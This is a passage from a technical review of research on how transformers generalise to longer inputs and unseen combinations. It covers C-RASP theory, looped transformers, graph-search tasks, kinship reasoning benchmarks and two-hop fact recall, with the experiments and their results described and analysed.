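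Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner gets the right answers $f(x)$ to all inputs $x$ of up to $n/2$ symbols. It chooses a transformer $T_n$ that gives all these answers and is nearly as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. If a single program of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, then there is some length $N_0$ such that

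$$T_n(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }n>N_0\text{ and all inputs }x\text{ of up to }n\text{ symbols}$$

The proof works by elimination. The preference for simplicity leaves the learner only finitely many procedures to choose from. Each wrong procedure makes a mistake at some length, so once the learner's examples cover all these lengths, only correct procedures remain.

The suitable programs include those in C-RASP, a programming language based on counting. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, a C-RASP program counts both letters and compares the totals. No C-RASP program computes parity. Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages for which the team had found a C-RASP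 program and failed on the four for which it had proved that no such program exists.

The theorem gives no value for $N_0$. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length from a limit on the size of the C-RASP program. Two small programs can agree on every input up to an enormous length and then differ. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. Ordinary tasks may need a much shorter training length, but a perfect score at ten times the training length doesn't guarantee right answers at a hundred times.

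Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories on 16 tasks with longer inputs. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 results, more than any other theory, but always predicting failure would have been right for ten. C-RASP wrongly predicted failure on a task that requires looking up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, although the extended version of C-RASP that Huang and colleagues used can express versions of this task. It also wrongly predicted success on two bracket tasks with limited nesting.

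### Inside a looped transformer

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer problems without more layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained such networks to use more passes on longer inputs, and they generalized to longer copying, parity and addition problems better than the comparison networks. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined how this design works and why it eventually fails.

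One of their tasks resembles the office questions, with a fixed set of facts and longer chains. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the network must output the entity at the end of the chain. It trained on inputs of up to 12 symbols, with feedback only on the final answer. On inputs of 15 symbols, the researchers could still read the right intermediate entity from the network's activity at every pass. The network kept this entity at the last position of the input, and at each pass it selected the next relation and updated the entity. When Liang and colleagues swapped in the activity for an entity from another problem, the network usually applied the next relation in the original problem to that entity. This is much more direct evidence of a step-by-step procedure than a good test score.

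The procedure failed on inputs of 30 symbols. Over relations 12 to 19, the network took the next step correctly 5.5 percent of the time on average. The researchers then ran it on the first 20 symbols of the same problem, copied the internal state at the last position, and put it into the longer run at the same pass. This raised the rate of correct next steps to 83.6 percent, although the states for the relations in the longer run hadn't changed.

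The network could therefore still apply the rule when it had a good state to work from, and its main problem was keeping that state usable in a longer input. The copied state also contains the result of the earlier steps, though, so part of the improvement may come from starting at the right entity. A second signal, which marks the relation to use next, also weakened. It stayed near 28 on the researchers' scale up to the fifteenth relation and fell to 9 by the twenty-third. After a first error, the network didn't recover for the rest of the chain. With a rising error rate and no recovery, accuracy falls faster than $(1-h)^K$.

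### Withholding pairs of steps as well

Longer problems are often made of the same short pieces as the training problems, so a model may solve them by recalling pieces it has stored. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (Lee, 2026) tries to prevent this by combining a length split with a compositional one. The task is like following two rows of three cups while someone rearranges them. Each row can be in six orders, so the two rows together have 36 possible states. Each row has its own two moves, and the result depends on the sequence in which they are made.

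Lee trained a network on sequences of eight moves in which a particular first-row move was never next to a particular second-row move. Every test sequence contained these two moves next to each other in both orders, and the longest had 1,048,576 moves. The network got the final state right in all 250 sequences at every length tested. At the two greatest lengths, three comparison networks with a similar output stage got at most 15 of 250 right, while guessing would get about 7.

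Lee says the split blocks "one direct local-transition memorization pathway". A model that has stored the effect of each ordered pair of moves has no entry for the missing pairs. Lee adds that other kinds of memorising remain possible. For example, a model could store the next state for each combination of state and single move, which takes 36 × 4 = 144 entries. All 144 entries can still be learned under the split, because each move still occurs in training after other moves. Applying this table repeatedly gives the right answer at every length, and it counts as a procedure for this task, just as chaining the forty stored facts does for questions about one office.

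Moves on different rows don't interfere, so the missing pairs would hardly affect a model that follows each row separately. Lee therefore repeated the experiment with two moves on the same row, which is a stronger test because their order matters, and got the same result.

The network also got considerable help from an output stage that rounds its internal state to the nearest of the 36 states, and from training feedback on single moves and on how many repetitions of a move cancel out. The comparison networks got feedback only on the final state. Similar networks also scored at chance on a simpler order-dependent task with six classes, so the missing pairs may not be why the comparison networks failed. The experiment is good evidence that a network with the right structure can track a state over a million steps, but weak evidence about whether ordinary networks rely on stored pairs.

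### When failure reflects limited resources

Linguists call people's trouble with deeply nested sentences a failure of performance rather than competence, and a low score on a length split may have the same cause. Someone who has to clap 48 times may lose count but still know how to count. Lake and Baroni remark that people might also fail on very long sequences of actions.

One way to find out is to supply the missing resource and test again. Replacing the looped transformer's state did this, as did writing down running results for parity. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar result on Sudoku. The total written reasoning was orders of magnitude longer than in training, but each segment stayed close to its training length. The paper calls this much easier than ordinary length generalisation, which we would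 expect if the difficulty lies in handling long segments.

The aid can also supply part of the rule. The written format for parity divides the problem into steps, so success shows that the network can take a single step, but not that it would have found the steps itself. If none of the aids tried helps, the network may still have learned the rule, because the experimenter may have supplied the wrong aid.

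Large language models show a similar contrast. When Altabaa and colleagues turned off written reasoning, none of the five models they tested could reliably compute parity, or even find the more common of two symbols, with 128 items. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size. This is consistent with a limit on how many steps a model can carry out without writing them down. The test isn't a length split, though, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the similar problems in GPT-5's training data were.

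### When success reflects a shortcut

If a model scores well on problems much longer than those in training, it can't be relying on a lookup table of whole training problems, or on any method that can join only a fixed number of stored pieces. It could still be using a shortcut that depends on only a small part of the problem, however long the problem is.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers, with labels to help match up the digits. On random sums, the models could handle longer numbers than in training, whether they wrote the answer from left to right or from right to left. On sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000, the models that wrote from right to left still did well at longer lengths, but those that wrote from left to right failed.

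Random sums rarely have long chains of carries. A carry into a column affects the carry out of it only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that checks only five places to the right of each digit would therefore get at least 99.95 percent of random 50-digit sums right. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues included more long chains in training, transformers that wrote the answer from left to right could also generalize to longer sums with long chains.

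Liang and colleagues found signs of a similar shortcut in a looped transformer. Each step of the task multiplies the current number by a given multiplier, adds 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 50, multiplying by 10 in one step and by 5 in the next always gives 6, whatever the starting number. A model can then ignore everything before those two steps. The network also solved chains longer than those in training for all five composite fixed numbers (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50), but for only one of the three primes (11, but not 19 or 29). With a prime, only multiplying by zero makes the earlier steps irrelevant.

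With 50 as the fixed number, the researchers found only weak traces of the early intermediate results in the network's activity, although its final answers were right. Those intermediate results may have been present in a form that their method couldn't detect. But if the network skipped the early steps, its score on longer chains would not show this. Lee's cup task rules out this shortcut because every move is reversible. Changing any one move changes the final state, so a model that uses only the last few moves will fail.

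## Graph problems given in the prompt: new graphs and longer paths

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Road maps and collections of linked facts are both graphs. In a typical task, the input names a start node and a goal node, and the model has to find a path between them.

An experimenter can hold out several parts of a graph problem separately: pairs of start and goal, single nodes or edges, whole graphs, or all routes above a certain length. A random split of the pairs is the weakest test, because a model that has stored its training answers can copy many test answers from them. Every stretch of a shortest route is also a shortest route between its two ends, so one 20-step training answer contains the answers to 209 shorter questions. Holding out a whole graph prevents this copying, because none of its nodes appear in a training answer.

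A model can read a graph from the prompt, or it can learn the graph during training and later answer questions about it from memory. If the prompt lists the edges, the experimenter can use a new graph for every question, so memorized routes won't help.

### Shortest routes on maps learned in pretraining

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, compared new maps with longer routes in a single experiment. They trained a small transformer in two stages. In the first, it learned to continue random walks on the training map and every test map, ten million walks in total. After this stage, the model's routes always followed open edges, but were never the shortest and were typically about 14 times longer than necessary.

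In the second stage, the model trained on shortest routes from the training map only. This map is a 50-by-40 grid of nodes with some edges blocked, and no training route had more than 20 steps. The prompt gave a start and a goal but no map, and the model had to write the route as compass directions without reasoning first. Any shortest route counted as correct.

The three test maps, with 900, 1,600 and 2,500 nodes, shared no nodes with the training map. On routes within the training lengths, success averaged 94 percent across the three maps. The model can't have copied these routes from its second stage of training, on shortest routes, so it must have learned a way of finding routes that also works on other maps. But the test maps were new only to that second stage. The model had already learned their layout from the random walks, and with no map in the prompt, it could not have navigated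 a map it had never trained on.

The random walks may have given the model examples of shortest routes as well as the layout. On an open grid, about one in 2,000 random 13-step walks is a shortest route, so ten million long walks probably contain many by chance. However, nothing in the walks distinguishes these stretches from the rest, and the model produced no shortest routes until the second stage.

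Tong and colleagues found some evidence of the method in the network's internal activity. They trained a probe to read the remaining distance to the goal from this activity on the training map, then tested it on another. There it picked the correct one of ten distance ranges 86 percent of the time. A model with this information could reach the goal by always moving to a neighbouring node that is closer to it, but the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

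The high score on new maps also required varied training questions. When training questions used only 4 percent of the training map's nodes, success on the test maps was 8 percent, and pairing these nodes in many more ways raised it only to 29 percent. With 32 percent of the nodes, the same change raised success from 47 to 91 percent.

### Why longer routes failed

Success fell sharply on routes of more than 20 steps. The fall was nearly the same on new maps as on the training map, so it had little to do with unfamiliar places. Longer routes may just give the model more chances to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves, both within the training lengths, and asked the model for each half separately.

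| Share of test routes | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | .774 | .530 |
| A half right | .920 | .893 |
| Both halves right | .846 | .796 |
| Whole route right, if both halves are | .811 | .589 |
| Whole route right and at least one half wrong | .082 | .061 |

Let $L$ mean that the model gets the long route right, and $H$ that it gets both halves right. Then

$$P(L)=P(L\mid H)\,P(H)+P(L,\ \text{not }H)$$

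For the longer group, this gives .589 × .796 + .061 = .530, as in the table. For the shorter group, it gives .811 × .846 + .082 = .768, slightly below the reported .774.

The formula can separate two causes of the fall. If only the halves had become harder, and the model had still completed 81.1 percent of the routes whose halves it could solve, success would have fallen to .811 × .796 + .061 = .707, a loss of about 6 points. If only the completion rate had fallen, success would have been .589 × .846 + .082 = .580, a loss of about 19 points. Most of the fall therefore comes from the model completing fewer of the routes whose halves it could solve.

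Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. The model can apply its rule over a short stretch but becomes unreliable when it has to keep applying the rule to its own earlier output. If the chance of error were the same at every step, the model would complete a whole route about as often as it gets both halves right, which is about 80 percent of the time for the longer group. It actually does so 53 percent of the time.

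The name describes the pattern, not its cause. Untrained position signals are an unlikely cause, since the random walks were much longer than any of these routes. The model may instead be misjudging distance. At the start of a 35-step route, the goal is farther away than in any shortest-route training example, so the model may take a wrong turn on its first step. If so, errors should cluster near the start of long routes, whereas a fault that accumulates would produce more errors later.

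Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest result raised success, but success still fell as routes got longer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, did no better than the best ordinary training. But making routes of 32 or 34 steps about 1 percent of the training data raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90 percent. Adding 22- and 24-step routes helped little, even at 12 percent of the data, and adding 80-step routes made the results worse. With 32-step routes in training, a 30-step test is no longer a length split, but the improvement shows that a network of this size can produce routes that long.

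### Searching a graph in the prompt

When the graph is given in the prompt, a model has to read the edges before it can search them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on lists of one-way edges in random order, followed by a start and a goal. The model had to name the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many steps ahead the model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones.

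Every question had its own graph, and the researchers removed any test question from training. The scores still depended heavily on how the training graphs were generated. Simple random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two. A network trained on 883 million of them did poorly at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included some graphs like that. A network trained on equal numbers of each lookahead up to 20 was almost perfect on every type of graph tested. New graphs from the same generator would have been a poor test of the first network, because most of them can be solved without a real search.

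A third network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond that. To explain this limit, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention links, which carry information from one position in the input to another, and traced which ones affected the answer. They found the same procedure in the trained networks for almost all the questions they examined, but did not find it in an untrained network.

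They call the procedure path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If node 1 reaches node 3, and node 3 reaches node 5, the next layer adds node 5 to the set for node 1. The network does this for all nodes at once, so the distance covered can double with each layer:

$$1\rightarrow 2\rightarrow 4\rightarrow 8\rightarrow 16$$

Four perfect doublings are enough for a lookahead of 12 and would also cover 13 to 16, but the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. Training did not penalise this, because the network had more layers than it needed for 12 steps. Failure on longer paths is therefore compatible here with a real search procedure whose reach depends on the number of layers and how fully the network uses each one.

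As Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum size of the training graphs, fewer runs learned the training task at all, a failure also seen in the transformers that never learned eight-digit parity. Making the networks larger did not reliably help. Networks that could write down their search step by step needed fewer layers, but they also had more trouble learning on larger graphs.

Test graphs can also be new but written in the same way as the training graphs. In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) renumbered the nodes in a set of graph problems and shuffled the edge lists. These changes leave the underlying problems the same, but a language model trained to solve such problems from text scored 15 percentage points lower. The model evidently relied on something about the order or numbering,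 which an ordinary test on new graphs would not have revealed.

Writing out a graph also makes the prompt long. In the same study, the edges of a 2,000-node graph took about 58,000 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. Poor results on large graphs may therefore come from the length of the prompt. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues avoided the list of edges by passing the graph to the language model through a separate network. Their system trained on graphs of up to 440 nodes and did much better than text-based models on graphs of 2,000. But on tasks whose difficulty grows with length, it also got worse as the graphs grew.

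### The depth of planning without written steps

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a graph whose size and depth can be varied separately. Several branches of equal length start from a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model must name the first node on that branch without writing any reasoning. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the path between the centre and the goal.

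In April 2026, Xu and colleagues reported how deep the branches could be before models did no better than guessing. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on the final answer. A small transformer learned to solve depth three but not depth four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached depth five. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, but with its reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt, it reached depth seven. These limits are generous, because a model counted as successful if it did reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

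The models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned could not learn graphs with two branches of six nodes, which have only 13 nodes in total. They could solve larger graphs with shorter branches, so the number of nodes was not the main obstacle.

In a length test, models trained on graphs of depth five or less did better than chance at depths up to eight, but models trained on depths six, seven or eight stayed at chance. A low score at a depth that was in training therefore doesn't mean that a model can't handle that depth. The model may have failed to learn the method from problems of that depth alone, but might be able to apply it there after learning it on easier ones.

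This also explains much of the difference from the networks that learned lookaheads of up to 20. Those networks trained on easy and hard searches together, so they could learn to look a few steps ahead and then extend the method. Xu and colleagues withheld the easier problems to see whether a model would find the method without them.

The errors are further evidence that the model's method works only over a limited distance. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B beyond its training depth, 95 percent of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. We would expect these errors from a model that traces the branch backwards from the goal but stops before reaching the node next to the centre. A model that had learned nothing about the branches would rarely make them.

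Writing out the steps removed the limit, at least up to the greatest depth tested. Models trained to write the path back from the goal needed only 20 weight updates to learn to solve problems with 20 steps of lookahead. The limit therefore applies to planning that a model does internally. Xu and colleagues consider this encouraging for people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning, since a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down.

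### Kinship stories

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) combined several splits in one benchmark. Each story describes a family, and the model has to work out a relationship that the story doesn't state. For example, if Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd's son is Jim, then Brett is Jim's grandfather. The names are random, and in the original experiments a program replaced them with placeholders, so knowing about a particular person didn't help.

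An early version of the benchmark shows that a high score at a chain length seen in training can mean little. Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, trained networks on 4,000 stories whose chains were all the same length. The table gives a recurrent network's percentage accuracy.

| Relations per story in training | Test: 3 | Test: 4 | Test: 5 | Test: 6 |
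|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 46.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | 100 | 48 | 0 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 47.6 | 100 | 100 |

A family with three levels and three children per person allows only 40 different chains of three relations, once gender is taken into account. With 4,000 training stories, each chain would occur about 100 times, so a lookup table of chains could explain the perfect score at that length. In the last row, the network trained on chains of six did badly on chains of three, which are easier for a person. The network had trouble with unfamiliar lengths in either direction, so the extra work in longer chains can't fully explain the errors.

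The 2019 benchmark held out 20 percent of the phrases describing relations and 10 percent of the possible chains of more than two relations. Every two-relation chain stayed in training, so a model could learn each rule, such as "a father's father is a grandfather". Training stories had up to three or four relations, and test stories had up to ten.

When the chains in both training and test had two or three relations, the best text-based network in the 2019 study scored 67 percent, while a network given the family graph instead of the text scored 100 percent. When Sinha and colleagues used the same phrases in training and test, the text-based networks did about as well as the graph network on the held-out chains, so most of the gap came from reading unfamiliar phrases. All the networks got worse as the chains grew longer.

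The graph network's perfect score also depended on the shape of the graph. Sinha and colleagues added facts that formed a second, longer path between two people on the main chain. The answer stayed the same and the main chain did not get longer, but accuracy fell to 24 percent. After training on stories with such side paths, the network scored 98 percent on them.

Longer chains can also require relations that are absent from training. Khalid and Schockaert give the example of finding someone's father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother. A model that works from left to right must represent a father's cousin, a relation it may never have seen in training. If it starts at the other end, it can treat the brother's mother as the daughter's own mother and reach the answer, a great-aunt, through more familiar relations. A low score on long chains may thus reflect relations missing from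 training or an unhelpful order of combining them, as well as length.

Crowd workers with limited time also made mistakes on these stories, getting over 70 percent right for chains of up to three relations but only 40 to 50 percent for longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports a system in which a language model with 7 billion parameters reads the story and a small added network combines the relations. The language model's weights stay fixed, and the added network uses rules it learned from stories with few relations. The table gives results on the 1,048 test stories for systems without hand-written rules.

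| System | Stories right |
|---|---|
| The 7-billion-parameter model alone, reasoning in writing | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6 to 61.9% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model with the added network | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2% |

The added network nearly doubled the small model's score, though GPT-5 did better without it. When the network received the correct family graphs instead of text, it got 1,039 of the 1,048 stories right, including all 826 with five to ten relations. The nine it missed were short stories for which the benchmark's rules give two different answers. So nearly all the errors on text come from reading the stories, which a single score for longer chains would not show.

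Two details weaken the evidence that the system reads and reasons as intended. Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions of the graph-based system on the test stories before settling on the final one, because the validation stories had only the short training lengths and couldn't reveal failures on longer chains. One of those versions scored 6.7 percent. The added component that scored 64.6 percent also read only 76.5 to 79.1 percent of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6 percent for the language model alone. It had learned to use some relation names as codes, without their usual meanings, that still led to right answers when the rules combined them.

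For a simpler task, Mohsenvand replaced the length test with a proof. Similar networks learned to answer questions such as "Is X an ancestor of Y?" from lists of up to 16 statements. Each network amounts to a finite table of rules, and two checks on each table proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task answer correctly for lists of any length. The proof assumes that the language model reads each statement correctly and that nobody in the family is their own ancestor.

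### Map size, distance and turns

A larger map can be no harder than a smaller one, because the start and the goal may still be close together. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) separated map size from the distance between start and goal in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to cross a square grid without stepping into a hole. The 1,000 training maps were between 3×3 and 6×6, and the larger test maps were between 7×7 and 10×10.

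One version of the model received a description of the map in words and reasoned in words. It got 58 percent of the larger maps right when the start and goal were placed at random, but 2 percent when the start and goal were at least six rows or columns apart, farther than in any training map. Its score on larger maps had come mostly from problems where the start and goal were no farther apart than in training.

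Two other versions, which received the map as coordinates, did much better. One described each move in words and then wrote down the new coordinates. The other wrote out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and records how it reached each one. A\* finds a route on any map that has one, if executed correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test maps | Words and coordinates | A\* steps |
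|---|---|---|
| Training sizes | 95 | 98 |
| Larger maps, random start and goal | 92 | 89 |
| Larger maps, start and goal far apart | 83 | 74 |
| Larger maps, route needs three directions | 22 | 48 |
| Larger maps, route needs all four directions | 2 | 17 |
| Training sizes, route needs five turns | 6 | 46 |
| Larger maps, route needs five turns | 2 | 11 |
| Larger maps, route needs eight turns | 0 | 1 |

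The later rows show that the A\* version executes the algorithm reliably only on fairly direct routes. The first three rows alone would have made it look like a good example of a learned procedure, with written steps to match. Even on maps of the training sizes, it failed more than half the time when the route needed five turns. Winding routes probably require a longer search and so a longer written record, so length may explain part of this failure. The number of turns still predicts this model's errors better than map size does.

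Neuhaus and colleagues then trained the A\* version on 1,000 more maps whose routes needed all four directions. Accuracy on new maps of this kind rose from 17 to 55 percent for the larger sizes. As with the longer routes in Tong and colleagues' study, the earlier failure came partly from gaps in the training data.

### Methods with limited reach

When a model succeeds on new graphs but fails on longer paths, it can't be relying only on answers stored for particular nodes, and it doesn't have a procedure that works for paths of every length. It may have learned a method that works on many graphs but only up to a certain distance. Success on new graphs may be all that matters to someone who will use the model on new maps with routes of similar length, but it is weak evidence that the model will handle longer routes.

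Several methods fit this pattern. The transformers that merged paths did search, but only within a limited range. A model that always traces a fixed number of steps back from the goal would also work on any graph with branches of the right length. If most short routes are fairly direct, a model could even succeed without searching, by heading towards the goal and going around small obstacles.

Comparing whole routes with their halves doesn't rule out this last method. Suppose the goal is ten squares east of the start, and a long wall between them forces the traveller to go eight squares north, ten east and eight south. This route has 26 steps, and its midpoint is just past the end of the wall. A model that heads straight for its goal can get from the start to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the goal, but it gets stuck at the wall when given the whole route. It can solve both halves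 because the experimenter has chosen a midpoint that leads it around the wall.

Sorting the test routes by directness as well as length would help tell these explanations apart. A model that only heads for the goal should fail on short routes with a large detour and succeed on long, direct ones. If recursive instability is the main problem, the model should do well on short routes with a large detour and become unreliable on long routes, even direct ones.

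## Facts stored in the model: questions that need two steps

Without a graph in its prompt, a model has to answer from what training stored in its weights. To say when Barack's wife was born, it must recall who his wife is, recall her birth year, and combine the two facts. Researchers often study this by training a network from scratch on invented facts, so they know exactly which facts and combinations it has trained on. In the experiments described here, the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

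Many of these experiments use a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts. A fact links the entity to another, randomly chosen one by one of 200 relations, which makes 40,000 facts in all. The network has to learn this rule:

$$(h,r_1,b)\wedge(b,r_2,t)\Rightarrow(h,r_1,r_2,t)$$

A question gives the starting entity $h$ and the relations $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the right answer is $t$. The question doesn't mention the entity in the middle, $b$, which is called the bridge.

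Wang and colleagues trained the network on all 40,000 facts individually. They then chose 95 percent of the facts at random and added two-step training questions that use only those. These 38,000 facts are "practised", and the other 2,000 are "isolated" because they never appear in the two-step training questions.

Suppose the model in the office example now has to remember the facts instead of reading them from a sheet. We can use four of those facts to show what is left to test. Suppose "Ann's mentor is Ben" and "Ben's manager is Cho" are practised, because each occurs in other two-step training questions, while "Raj's auditor is Ben" and "Ben's deputy is Dee" are isolated.

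| Held-out question | Fact for the first step | Fact for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the manager of the mentor of Ann? | practised | practised |
| Who is the manager of the auditor of Raj? | isolated | practised |
| Who is the deputy of the mentor of Ann? | practised | isolated |
| Who is the deputy of the auditor of Raj? | isolated | isolated |

This split withholds particular facts from every training combination, as SCAN's "jump" split does with a word. It is not entity-disjoint. As Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, practised and isolated facts share the same entities and relations. Ben, Raj and "deputy" all occur in other two-step training questions, so unfamiliar names can't explain a failure on the last question.

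A random split would show none of this. There are 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 two-step questions, and each fact appears in about 40 of them. If the experimenter held out questions at random, almost every fact would still appear in training as the first step of some questions and the second step of others, and the test would contain only questions like the first one in the table.

### Practised and isolated facts

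In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on about 273,600 two-step questions. On average, each practised fact was the first step of 7.2 of these questions and the second step of another 7.2.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99 percent of its training examples correctly. Until then, its best score on new questions about practised facts was 9.2 percent. After roughly fifty times as much training, that score was almost perfect. This late improvement is called grokking, and researchers first found it in small arithmetic tasks. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the network still scored zero after 2 million steps.

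The same kind of network did use isolated facts in a comparison task. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network on all the values and on comparisons that used only some of them. After long training, it could also compare entities using values that had appeared in no training comparison. The failure on two-step questions therefore needs a more specific explanation than that isolated facts are unavailable for reasoning.

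### Why the second step fails

Wang and colleagues looked for the explanation inside the network by swapping internal states between questions to see which swaps changed the answer, and by matching states to the entities they most resembled. In the trained network, the first five layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, and the last three look up the second fact.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store. The network therefore has to store "Ben's manager is Cho" twice, once for each step. Training doesn't push the network to store a second copy of "Ben's deputy is Dee", because that fact is never the second step of a training question. When a test question does need it as the second step, the network still identifies the bridge, Ben, correctly, but its upper layers don't store who his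 deputy is. Comparison questions need only one copy of each fact, because the lower layers look up both facts in parallel.

This account also suggests why long training helps. A network that memorises each training answer must store 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items, while two copies of every fact are at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner.

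If the problem is that the upper layers lack their own copy of the facts, letting them use the lower layers' copy should solve it. Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, and the network slowly learned to combine isolated facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also found that sharing weights was enough in looped transformers trained on a graph of the same size.

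Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the explanation without sharing weights. After ordinary training, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using internal states instead of words as input. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second step rose substantially, although the network never trained on a two-step question that used those facts. This is strong evidence for Wang and colleagues' account, because the extra training gave the upper layers the facts they lacked but no examples of combining them.

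### Separating the two steps

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in pairs, so their score of zero doesn't show which step fails. Ye and colleagues tested all four kinds of question separately, with 3,000 questions of each kind. The network first learned to answer new questions about two practised facts. Much later, it also succeeded when the first fact was isolated, but it never did when the second was.

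In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed some practised facts from the second step of every training question but kept them in the first. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts in the second step but did as well as before on the rest. On three-step questions, it could use an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second or third.

The success with isolated first steps is less impressive than it sounds. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so its internal state after "Raj, auditor" is the same whether the question stops there or continues with "manager". Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because the network relies on internal states that the practised facts have already shaped. The success also depended on the mix of facts, occurring when 20 percent were isolated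 but not when half were.

A model may answer new questions that combine two practised facts without working through both steps. Ye and colleagues trained one network on two-step questions alone, without any single facts, and it still learned to answer new ones, though more slowly. It could have grouped phrases that lead to the same answers and used the answers for one phrase to fill gaps in another's, like the lookup table in the random split of the office questions. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) found that accuracy on held-out two-step questions closely followed the number of training examples that supported such a grouping. One example is enough in principle, but the network needed more in practice. A high average on practised facts can therefore hide failures on rare combinations.

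### Adding facts to a trained network

A network with shared weights can eventually answer all four kinds of question in the table, so it seems to have learned a general rule for combining facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether the rule extends to facts the network learns later. They took networks that had passed these tests and trained them further on 2,000 new facts about the same entities. They also included 8,000 old facts and the two-step questions that could be made from them.

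The network could use a new fact as the first step almost at once. When the new fact was the second step, the network found the right bridge entity but not the answer. To find the answer, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. Passing the tests on isolated facts therefore showed only that the network could combine the 40,000 facts in its original training set, not any two facts it knows.

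He and colleagues also trained a network that had a similar learning curve but apparently used a different method. They added training questions that used every isolated fact as a second step, always after a practised first step. Accuracy on questions with two isolated facts again rose late in training, but they could not read the right bridge entity from the middle layers. That alone is weak evidence of a different method, because Ye and colleagues found that a network can use a bridge entity in a form that doesn't translate into a word. This network's failure to combine new facts with old ones after further training, which the other networks could do, is better evidence.

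### Changing only the training examples

Shared weights are one way to make isolated facts usable in the second step. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, left the standard transformer unchanged and changed how the training data presented the single facts. They showed each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Type of example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
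|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Ben | deputy | | Dee |
| Two-step question | Ann | mentor | manager | Cho |
| Single fact with placeholder | placeholder | Ben | deputy | Dee |

In the new format, "deputy" occupies the position of the second relation in a two-step question, and "Ben" is where the network would normally have worked out the bridge. No isolated fact appeared in a two-step training question.

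Venuto and Venuto ran their main experiments on a smaller graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations. With the original training data, accuracy on two isolated facts stayed near zero. With the added examples, it eventually reached 100 percent. Removing parts of the new training data had these effects:

| Training data | Two practised facts | Two isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| All facts also shown with the placeholder | succeeds | succeeds |
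| Only isolated facts shown with the placeholder | succeeds | fails |
| All practised facts and some isolated facts shown with the placeholder | succeeds | partly succeeds |
| All facts shown with the placeholder, but no two-step questions | fails | fails |

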